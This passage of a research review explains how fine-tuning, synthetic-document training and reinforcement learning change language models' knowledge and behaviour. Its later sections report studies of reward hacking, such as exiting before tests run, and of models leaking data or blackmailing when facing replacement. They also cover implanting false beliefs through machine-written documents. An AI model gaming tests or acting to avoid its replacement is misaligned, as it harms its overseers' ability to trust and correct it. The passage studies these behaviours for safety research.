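They then checked whether the two directions had merged into one fact inside the models. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between two unrelated facts. This suggests that the model stores each direction separately, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated link between them. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) offers a related explanation, that the network fails to bind what it learns about a thing into a single concept.

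Models that can use the words on both sides of a gap are better at reversing facts, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that they still sometimes fail. According to *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026), current remedies for failures to reverse or combine facts are specialised.

A model can still have partial access to the reverse fact. Many models can't name a person's child but can recognise the right name in a list. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, took four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the probability of the parent's name after each candidate child's name. On lists of 64 names, this method picked out a true child 87.9% of the time, compared with 73.4% for scoring the children's names directly with a correction for how common each name is. The weights held a usable link from child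 to parent, which training had not suppressed, but the models used it poorly when a question started from the parent.

### Facts that a model recalls but doesn't combine

Many useful questions require combining two facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts that they then recalled perfectly. When the models had to combine two separately learned facts and answer immediately, they did no better than chance. They did well when they could write out the intermediate step (chain-of-thought reasoning).

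Answering immediately is hard because the network has to find the first fact and use it to look up the second in one pass through its layers. Pretraining doesn't give small models much of this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability barely emerged in its largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and suggests that larger models may well do better.

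Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied what happens inside the network when it can recall two facts but can't combine them. They call this the knowing-using gap. Their facts came from two public databases, one biomedical and one about academic papers.

They first checked that the facts were new. Six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3 families, each answered 1,000 of the recall questions before any fine-tuning. They got 3.8–4.9% right on the biomedical facts and 5.0–6.0% on the academic ones, and the larger models did no better. In the runs that trained on the facts for only one question, the researchers also removed any fact the model could already recall. This is good evidence that the models couldn't state the facts, but the check counts only each model's most probable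 answer, so a fact whose correct answer had a 2% probability would count as new. The Llama model with the symptom terms learned that kind of partly known fact fastest.

The models then trained on single facts and sat two kinds of test:

- **Chaining** requires two facts in sequence. A model learns that the embryo expresses a gene called IGFBP3, and separately that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test asks which drug targets the gene that the embryo expresses, without naming the gene.
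- **Intersection** asks what two things have in common. A model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB also carries propiolactone, along with distracting facts such as a side effect of acitretin. The test asks which protein carries both.

After training on 1,000 biomedical facts, Qwen-2.5-7B had a recall accuracy of 0.996, but it scored 0.774 on intersection and 0.124 on chaining. Intersection is easier because the model has already been trained to give the correct answer. For example, it can answer the question about acitretin by repeating what it learned about the drug's carrier. In chaining, the model has to find a gene that the question doesn't mention.

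The gap between recall and chaining didn't depend much on how many facts the models learned. With anywhere from 100 to 10,000 facts, Qwen-2.5-3B had near-perfect recall but never scored above 0.18 on chaining. In another experiment, smaller models learned only the facts needed for one question at a time. With LoRA, they memorised the facts in about 10 epochs and eventually answered about a third of the chaining questions, typically five or six epochs later. Full fine-tuning raised that share to about 60% for the Qwen models but made no real difference for Llama.

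### Self-patching

If a fact is somewhere in the network but the reasoning doesn't use it, moving it might help. Dai and colleagues tested this by copying activations from one layer of a model to another, which they call self-patching. For the question about the embryo, it works like this:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the question and save its activations for the word "embryo" after one layer, say layer 21.
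2. Run the model on the same question again. When it reaches a different layer, say layer 14, replace the activations for "embryo" with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and check whether the model now answers "mecasermin".
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

As with steering, a correct answer suggests that the weights already held what was needed, because the copied activations come from the model's own attempt at the same question.

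| Model, biomedical facts | Recall | Chaining | Chaining with the best patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.998 | 0.078 | 0.440 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.997 | 0.114 | 0.542 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.504 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.994 | 0.102 | 0.316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.993 | 0.126 | 0.404 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.986 | 0.182 | 0.458 |

The last column gives upper bounds on what a patch of this kind could recover. Dai and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 28 layers, such as Qwen-2.5-1.5B, has 784 pairs, and the researchers could pick the one that worked only because they already knew the answer. A user with a new question therefore couldn't get the 0.504 accuracy listed for Qwen-2.5-7B.

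With so many attempts, some answers might be right by luck. To check this, the researchers copied in activations from an unrelated question, which raised Qwen-2.5-7B only to 0.194. This comparison is a bit generous to self-patching, because they copied the unrelated activations only into the same layer they came from, which gives one attempt per layer instead of one per pair of layers. A second check is more convincing. In about 500 runs where Qwen-2.5-7B had memorised the facts but never chained them, patching the word for the starting entity (here, "embryo") scored 0.64, compared with 0.14 for patching a random position.

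The patches that worked best copied activations from early or late layers into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning often stores a fact where the model can recall it directly but where the middle layers, which do the multi-step reasoning, can't use it in time. Part of the gain may instead come from extra computation, because copying from a late layer to a middle one sends the activations through the layers in between a second time. Extra computation can't explain all of the gain, because copying from early layers also worked, and that skips some computation.

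Repeating the scan during training showed that, around the time a model memorised the facts, some patches already produced the right answer to the chaining question, although the model usually failed without them. With more training, a wider range of patches worked, and in successful runs the model eventually needed none. In the other runs, progress stopped before that point, which the fading push described earlier would explain. Once the model can recall both facts, their loss is close to zero, and training has almost nothing left to correct.

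Asking Qwen-2.5-7B to write out its reasoning, without any patch, raised chaining from 0.124 to 0.390. Chain-of-thought worked much better in the 2024 experiments, perhaps because their training data included examples of combining facts in writing.

### A training fix

Since the ordinary loss fades too early, Dai and colleagues added a second term to it. The new term pulls the activations in a middle layer towards those in a later layer, for the tokens of the entity that the question starts from:

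$$L = L_{\text{recall}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{i \in T} \frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - h_i^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $T$ is the set of those tokens, $h_i$ denotes the activations for token $i$ at the given layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. The middle layer is halfway through the network, and the late layer is three-quarters through. Training treats the late activations as a fixed target, so this term changes only the layers up to the middle one. The model still trains only on single facts and needs no patching afterwards.

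Chaining accuracy rose from 0.096 to 0.187 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.085 to 0.166 on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, but the gains on two small Llama models were only about 20%. Recall stayed at 0.978 or above. Applying the same pull to the tokens just before the entity had no effect, so the gains seem to depend on where the model represents the entity.

This is better evidence for the explanation than self-patching, because the researchers fixed one pair of layers for each model instead of choosing a pair for every question. They did, however, choose the position of the layers in a pilot on Qwen-2.5-3B, using that model's chaining score. The method is still a weak remedy, since a model using it combines two facts correctly only 19% of the time. For now, putting the facts in the prompt is much simpler.

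### Active and inert facts

A person who is told that Paris, Rome and Madrid belong to the "crab" group and Tokyo and Delhi to the "zebra" group will probably put Munich with the crabs, because they know which continent each city is on. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested whether language models also use facts they know to learn new tasks. They call a fact active if it helps the model learn in this way, and inert if the model can recall it but it doesn't help.

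They started with relations that models learn in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in. For each relation, they replaced each answer with a random animal, so that Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on some of the places and their animals, presented as details from a novel, without mentioning continents. They tested it on places that were not in the training examples, such as Munich. Memorising the examples would not help with Munich, so the model could do better than guessing only by using something it already knew about the city.

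Before the fine-tuning, they had measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's activations for the place name. They measured this for 70 relations in 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but some relations carried over to new cases far better than others. The probe's accuracy on a relation predicted how well that relation carried over, with a linear correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 across the 70 relations within each model.

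The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled together for the model's recall of the original relation, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how often the places or people appeared in a large body of pretraining text. These controls were needed because a well-known relation might be both easy to read and easy to build on, and having few possible answers makes both easier. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories barely changed the correlation in the one model they tested this on.

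Recall was a worse predictor of success on new cases. Its correlation with success was 0.63 to 0.74, falling to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy. So two relations that a model recalls equally well can differ a lot in how much they help it learn.

The models' mistakes supported the same conclusion. If a model wrongly gave Munich the zebra, it was treating Munich as though it were in Asia. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of such mistakes, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

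This is strong evidence that linear readability predicts which facts are active, but it doesn't establish that readability makes them active. Mehri and Schütze did not make a relation easier to read and then check whether it became more useful. Their task also resembles a linear probe, since both require learning a rule from activations to labels. A task that needed a different kind of rule might depend on other properties of the fact. Because all of the original relations came from pretraining, it remains open whether facts learned in fine-tuning tend to be active or inert.

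### What "the model has learned this fact" can mean

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on two facts, that Dr Okafor works at the Leeds clinic and that the clinic closes on Fridays. The hospital could mean at least three things by saying that the model has learned where Dr Okafor works.

The weakest is recall, where the model answers "Leeds" when asked where she works. Fine-tuning can nearly always achieve this, but the same model may fail to name her when asked who works in Leeds, so a test of recall should include questions in both directions.

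In a stronger sense, knowing a fact means being able to use it in reasoning. For example, to answer whether Dr Okafor can see a patient on Friday, the model has to combine two facts. Its ability to recall each fact is a poor predictor of whether it will combine them correctly in a single step.

The third meaning is that the fact helps the model learn other things. The hospital later trains the model on the badge colours of other staff, and everyone else in Leeds has a green badge. If the fact about Dr Okafor is active, the model should be more likely to say that her badge is green too.

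A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a developer has to test the kind of learning the product needs. To diagnose a failure on the Friday question, the developer can ask it in three ways: directly, with instructions to write out the steps, and with both facts in the prompt. If the model fails only when asked directly, it can already do the job when it writes out the steps.

The same applies to tests of dangerous knowledge, because a user can ask for each fact separately and combine them without the model's help.

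## Training on written documents to change what a model believes

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that all present a chosen claim as true, whether or not it is. Researchers have used SDF to implant the false claims that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F) and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Researchers want the model to use an implanted claim wherever it is relevant, even when nobody asks about it.

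Researchers change what a model believes partly to see what else changes as a result. For example, OpenAI trained models on documents describing how a grader scores the models' work. One version described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, and the other described a grader that rewards honestly admitting failure. The researchers then measured how much a model's honesty depended on which version it had learned.

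### From a claim to a trained model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted claims like this:

1. State the claim, such as "cakes bake best at 450°F".
2. Describe a world in which the claim holds. The description runs to several paragraphs, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, it should settle whether a year is still the same length.
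3. Have a language model list kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and then specific ideas for each kind.
4. Have a model write each document, criticise it and revise it.
5. Train on the documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, using the same loss as pretraining. Each synthetic document starts with a short tag, which the loss leaves out. Without the web pages and the tag, the model brings up the claim in reply to unrelated questions.
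6. Test whether the model believes the claim.

Their main runs used 40,000 documents per claim, or about 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate. The planning step makes such large numbers possible. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a pipeline with 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type. Each of the resulting 33,000 ideas becomes 1 to 10 documents.

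Models typically began to accept a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The Gemini 1.5 experiments, in which training on articles worked badly, used at most 100,000 tokens, so the amount of text may explain much of the difference in results.

Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents, some of which still contained placeholders like "[Name Here]", and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the described world and stating the claim more directly both helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less. Attributing the claim to famous institutions instead of invented ones made no difference. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the world description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks that used the claim indirectly.

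### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They measured it for 24 false claims, which they implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and compared SDF with two other methods.

One method was prompting, which puts the claim in the instructions the model reads before a conversation. The researchers wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the best. The other method, AlphaEdit, edits the model's weights directly. It treats a matrix of weights as a lookup table in which the activations for "France" lead to "Paris", and changes the matrix so that they lead to "Rome" instead. Because each edit links one subject to one object, the researchers had to break each world description into many single-sentence edits.

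They first tested whether the model used the claim in tasks only distantly related to it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should set that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for faster oven wear when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. SDF and prompting passed on most claims, but weight editing mostly failed. An edit needs a short subject and object to work cleanly, but a short sentence such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect the edits into one story. Making more edits per claim didn't help.

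The researchers then tested whether the belief survived a challenge. In one version, they told the model that its fine-tuning had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. The researchers also implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and found that up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking did not consistently reduce its belief in them.

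Last, to compare the implanted claims with genuine knowledge, they trained a linear probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. After either SDF or prompting, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. Since the prompted models dropped the same claims under pressure, passing this probe is fairly weak evidence of belief.

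They also built a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 ordinary facts, trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, and tested it on the remaining one. It identified most of the false claims, and the ones it missed were the most plausible.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the belief survive challenges? | Did it escape the stricter probe? |
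|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | All claims did |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | 3 of 5 did |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | No |
| Contradiction of basic world knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | No |

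The first row is less impressive than it looks. The real events in that group were surprising, so the original model already tended to favour the false versions. The stricter probe's successes also don't prove that a model disbelieves a claim, because it may only represent the claim differently. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected this difference.

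As the last row shows, claims that contradict basic knowledge needed more documents and were still fragile. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim explained around 60% of the variation in how well SDF later implanted it. This fits the way the loss works, since training has to raise the probability further when a claim starts with a very low one. But Slocum and colleagues found that SDF worked at least as well on larger models, so false claims aren't necessarily harder to implant in a better-informed model.

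### One belief, or a collection of habits

The model trained on a false law of gravity used an inverse cube law when it solved physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text containing the same law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. It's hard to say what this model believes about gravity, because no single belief seems to explain both behaviors.

There is a good argument for not worrying about whether a model "really" believes something. Nobody can observe a belief directly, even in another person, so people infer beliefs from what others say and do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work Slocum and colleagues draw on, held that a system has a belief if attributing the belief to it reliably predicts its behaviour. If a model sets ovens to 450°F, budgets for the wear and defends the temperature in a debate, saying that it "doesn't really believe it"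 doesn't help predict anything else it will do. On this view, the gravity model has a partial belief, and the tests show where it applies.

A model can also behave consistently because it is playing a part. Slocum and colleagues checked for this by instructing an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true. It scored well on direct questions, and its score fell only when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. So the direct questions couldn't distinguish belief from pretence, and a model that was better at staying in character might pass the harder test too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that implanting a claim doesn't guarantee that the model believes it, so researchers must check with the same imperfect methods they would use for any other belief.

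Reward hacking means earning a high reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to cheat in this way can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. A known remedy is to add a prompt during training that describes cheating as acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether implanting a belief before this training would have the same effect.

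Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. The model then passed tests of belief adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including the debate test. Next, the researchers used RL to train models with and without this document training on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, until the models cheated nearly every time. They scored each model's misbehaviour across ten measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs, while the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Prompting did reduce misbehaviour.

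The model could defend the claim in a debate, but the claim didn't shape its later learning as a real belief should have. Mehri and Schütze describe a similar failure with facts they call inert, which a model can recall but doesn't build on. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad behaviour, and that this outweighed any protective effect. When they used documents to create a link the model didn't already have, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, the same RL did make its ethical answers more consequence-based. They tested only one model on one set of coding problems, so it's unclear how general this is. But it gives a reason to describe an implanted belief by the situations in which it holds, including later training.

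### Documents about how a model behaves

Training documents can also describe the model itself. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated one set of documents in which Claude, Anthropic's model, often cheats for reward, and another in which it never does. The documents discussed cheating without giving examples. Training the largest model they tested on the first set raised its rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training it on the second set instead lowered the rate to 3.5%. Realistic post-training then removed most of the effect, including nearly all attempts to tamper with a program's tests.

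Anthropic researchers have since tried to instil values this way. Many developers write a model spec or constitution, a document that sets out how their model should behave, and then fine-tune on examples of that behaviour. But the examples usually fit more than one set of values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its spec and the reasons for it.

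In the simplest experiment, researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attribute a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attribute the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which included statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

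A second experiment tested safety. The model acted as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking private data. Researchers call such harmful actions agentic misalignment. The test was very different from the fine-tuning examples, which were ordinary one-turn conversations.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
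|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

After training on the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed only about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data to reach a similar score. But on Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on a large number of examples with written reasoning worked about as well without the documents, so the documents may matter less for developers who can get plenty of examples.

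Some models trained on rules without explanations twisted those rules to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time. The rate fell to 12% when the spec had more detailed rules and to 2% when it explained the reasons for the rules.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from Anthropic's own models. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

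The same post compares training on good behaviour alone with training on good behaviour and the reasons for it. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do harm in situations much like the test, which reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Expanding that dataset to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives careful advice also lowered it to about 1%, even though the AI never has to choose an action itself in those conversations.

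The model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think?" This suggests that the values hadn't fully become its own and that some of what it had learned was still knowledge about a character.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found a much smaller effect. The researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs making good choices, and a second copy on documents about AIs making bad ones. The two models differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but scored about the same on realistic conversations and agent tasks. In the conversations, both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set, perhaps because training on any discussion of the subject makes it more prominent in the model.

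These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs, and its later training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no examples of good conduct. If documents work mainly by changing how a model learns from such examples, they should have little effect in this setup.

### Teaching, or giving later training something to elicit

A language model can learn new rules from written documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a programming language, "Python 4", whose rules no model could have seen before. After training on documents about it, the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air applied four of the rules in 74.6% of the test problems that required them, against 0.4% without the documents. They then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 examples that demonstrated four other rules, and its use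 of the original four fell to 49.6%. The fine-tuning had therefore suppressed or overwritten part of what the model had learned from the documents.

Values are harder to classify, because a model already knows what affordability is. If documents simply teach it to prefer cheap things, the preference should appear with or without the cheese examples. If they give the examples something to elicit, the documents should have more effect when the examples follow. Let $T_{dc}$ be the strength of the preference, where $d$ is 1 if the model trained on the documents and $c$ is 1 if it trained on the cheese examples. The extra effect of combining them is

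$$(T_{11} - T_{01}) - (T_{10} - T_{00})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents with the cheese examples, and the second is their effect without them. Baines and colleagues calculated this for both values in six open models. Of the twelve results, six were clearly above zero, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero, so the effect is real but unreliable. In several models, the documents alone shifted the preference, which means they taught some of it directly.

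The safety result held up better. When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions fell to 6% with the documents and to 44% without them. But harmful actions rose to 31% when 2% of the fine-tuning examples went against the spec, and to 67%, about the original model's level, when 20% did.

Another of their experiments shows how much later training matters. In an invented shipping world, a model assigns crews to voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. GLM-4.5-Air was trained first on documents about AIs that follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same answer. In cases where the two methods disagreed, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%.

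A change that large from so few examples looks much more like elicitation than teaching. The model could already follow either motive, and selecting between things a model can already do takes very little information, as in the measurements by Donoway and colleagues. The model also retained the knowledge from the documents. In conversation, the 13% model described the charter about as accurately as the 90% model, and was about as likely to claim that it put rules before profit.

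## What reinforcement learning adds to reasoning skill

Reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers trains a model on its own solutions, with little more than right-or-wrong marks as feedback, rather than on documents or example answers that someone else wrote. Yet this kind of training raised one 4-billion-parameter model's score on hard competition problems from 10% to 19%. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has learned to do something new or has only become more likely to do what it already could.

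### Learning from right-or-wrong marks

This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't.

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and GRPO scores each solution against the rest of its group:

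$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes solutions with a positive score more probable and those with a negative score less probable. If 2 of 8 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

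If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this affects exactly the problems for which a model most needs a new approach. It can happen even on problems the model sometimes solves. If the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains a right solution about 8% of the time. At 0.01%, only about one group in 1,250 does.

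The same limit makes RL a poor way to teach arbitrary facts. A model that guessed the seven digits of ataxia's identifier, HP:0001251, at random would be right about once in ten million attempts. RL is better suited to skills because many problems share them. Training on problems the model sometimes solves changes weights it also uses on harder ones, so it may start to solve problems for which it never earned a reward.

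### Pass@k

The standard way to measure what a model can reach is pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, call it "sharpening" when training raises pass@1 but does little for pass@k at large $k$, or even lowers it. They call it "expansion" when pass@k rises at large $k$ too.

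An example with two problems shows how pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. Algebra solves problem A half the time and never solves problem B. Listing all the cases solves B one time in eight and never solves A. The base model uses algebra on 60% of its attempts and lists cases on the other 40%. RL on problems that mostly suit algebra then raises the model's use of algebra to 99% of attempts.

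| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt on A | 30% | 49.5% |
| Success per attempt on B | 5% | 0.125% |
| pass@1 | 17.5% | 24.8% |
| pass@64 | 98.1% | 53.8% |

RL has elicited the model's use of algebra and suppressed its listing of cases, without changing how well it can do either. On average, fewer than one of its 64 attempts now lists cases, so the model usually misses problem B.

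*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes real models in a similar way, distinguishing between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In Qwen and Gemma models, RL raised pass@k at large $k$ on some tasks and lowered it on others, and the solutions showed that the models' strategies had shifted.

### The case for selection

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that RL mainly selects among solutions a model could already produce, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. They compared models, mostly Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL versions scored higher at pass@1, but the original models overtook them at pass@$k$ once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark,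 the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

On AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the RL model solved. The researchers also measured the probability the base model assigned to the RL model's solutions, and found that they resembled the solutions the base model was most likely to write. They checked only two problems this way, so the result adds little evidence.

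The main result is more convincing because distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every $k$. This shows that the test can detect expansion when it happens. Yue and colleagues also tried six RL algorithms, more solutions per problem and more random sampling, but none of these closed the gap with the base model at large $k$.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved after RL but got wrong before it, when the original model always wrote its most probable token. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, so RL didn't make them solvable for the first time. But they weren't very hard for the original model, since a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on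 average.

Much of the early gain in their main experiment came from answer formatting, because the reward required the model to put its final answer inside a particular marker. Over 600 steps of RL, the share of answers that were both right and correctly marked rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were right in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Steering the original model along the directions that RL had strengthened had about the same effect. But when the researchers trained for 2,000 more steps, the share of right answers in any format reached 40.8%, so much of RL's effect can appear only in longer runs.

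In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find where in a solution the gain from RL comes from. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and an RL-trained copy side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model supplied the next token when both models ranked the same token highest, and the RL model supplied it when their top tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions.

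| How the model wrote its solution | pass@1 | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, plus the base model's own top token wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| RL model's token wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

The RL model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model often starts calculating right away. One word contains no mathematics, so the 35% clearly comes from elicitation.

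The rest of the gain is harder to classify. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per solution. The researchers also had to run the RL model at every position to decide where to use it. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. When the researchers inserted "Wait", which the RL model uses often, at fixed kinds of position, the base model's score fell to 4.5%. So the gain depends on writing the right words at the right moments, and the base model may have lacked that skill even though it could write nearly all of the remaining text.

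If RL only exaggerated the base model's preferences, exaggerating them without training should work as well. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this by sampling responses with their probabilities raised to the fourth power, which favours the most likely ones. This recovered 18% of the 4-billion-parameter model's RL gain on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME, a harder benchmark. The experiment is imperfect because this way of sampling also left more of the long AIME solutions without a final answer.

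The RL model's lead over the base model had disappeared by $k = 256$, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Both scored about 61%, but the mixed solutions reached 67.5%. The RL model's decisions apparently helped on problems that it rarely solved itself, so its own pass@256 understates the value of what it learned.

### The case for new skill

It's hard to tell whether RL adds a skill to an ordinary model because nobody knows exactly what the model learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that each took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied RL to problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

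On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which is the sharpening Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, whether RL raised pass@128 depended on the training set. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations in 128 attempts, but almost never solved problems with 15 to 20. RL on the 11-to-14 group raised pass@128 on both groups, by as much as 42 points. The gains vanished when the training problems were too easy or too hard, which makes sense under GRPO because a group of solutions that are all right or all wrong gives no training signal.

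The researchers also tested whether RL could carry a skill into a new setting, such as from problems about a zoo to problems about a school. RL succeeded when at least 1% of the pretraining examples were very simple problems from the new setting, but not when the share was 0.1% or zero.

These results offer a good explanation for the disagreement. Pretraining data covers standard mathematics and programming tests thoroughly, which leaves RL less to add there. One way to check this is to apply RL before a model has seen much data. Bansal and colleagues applied it to a 1-billion-parameter model at points throughout pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. Some of the earliest runs did not improve, and these figures exclude them.

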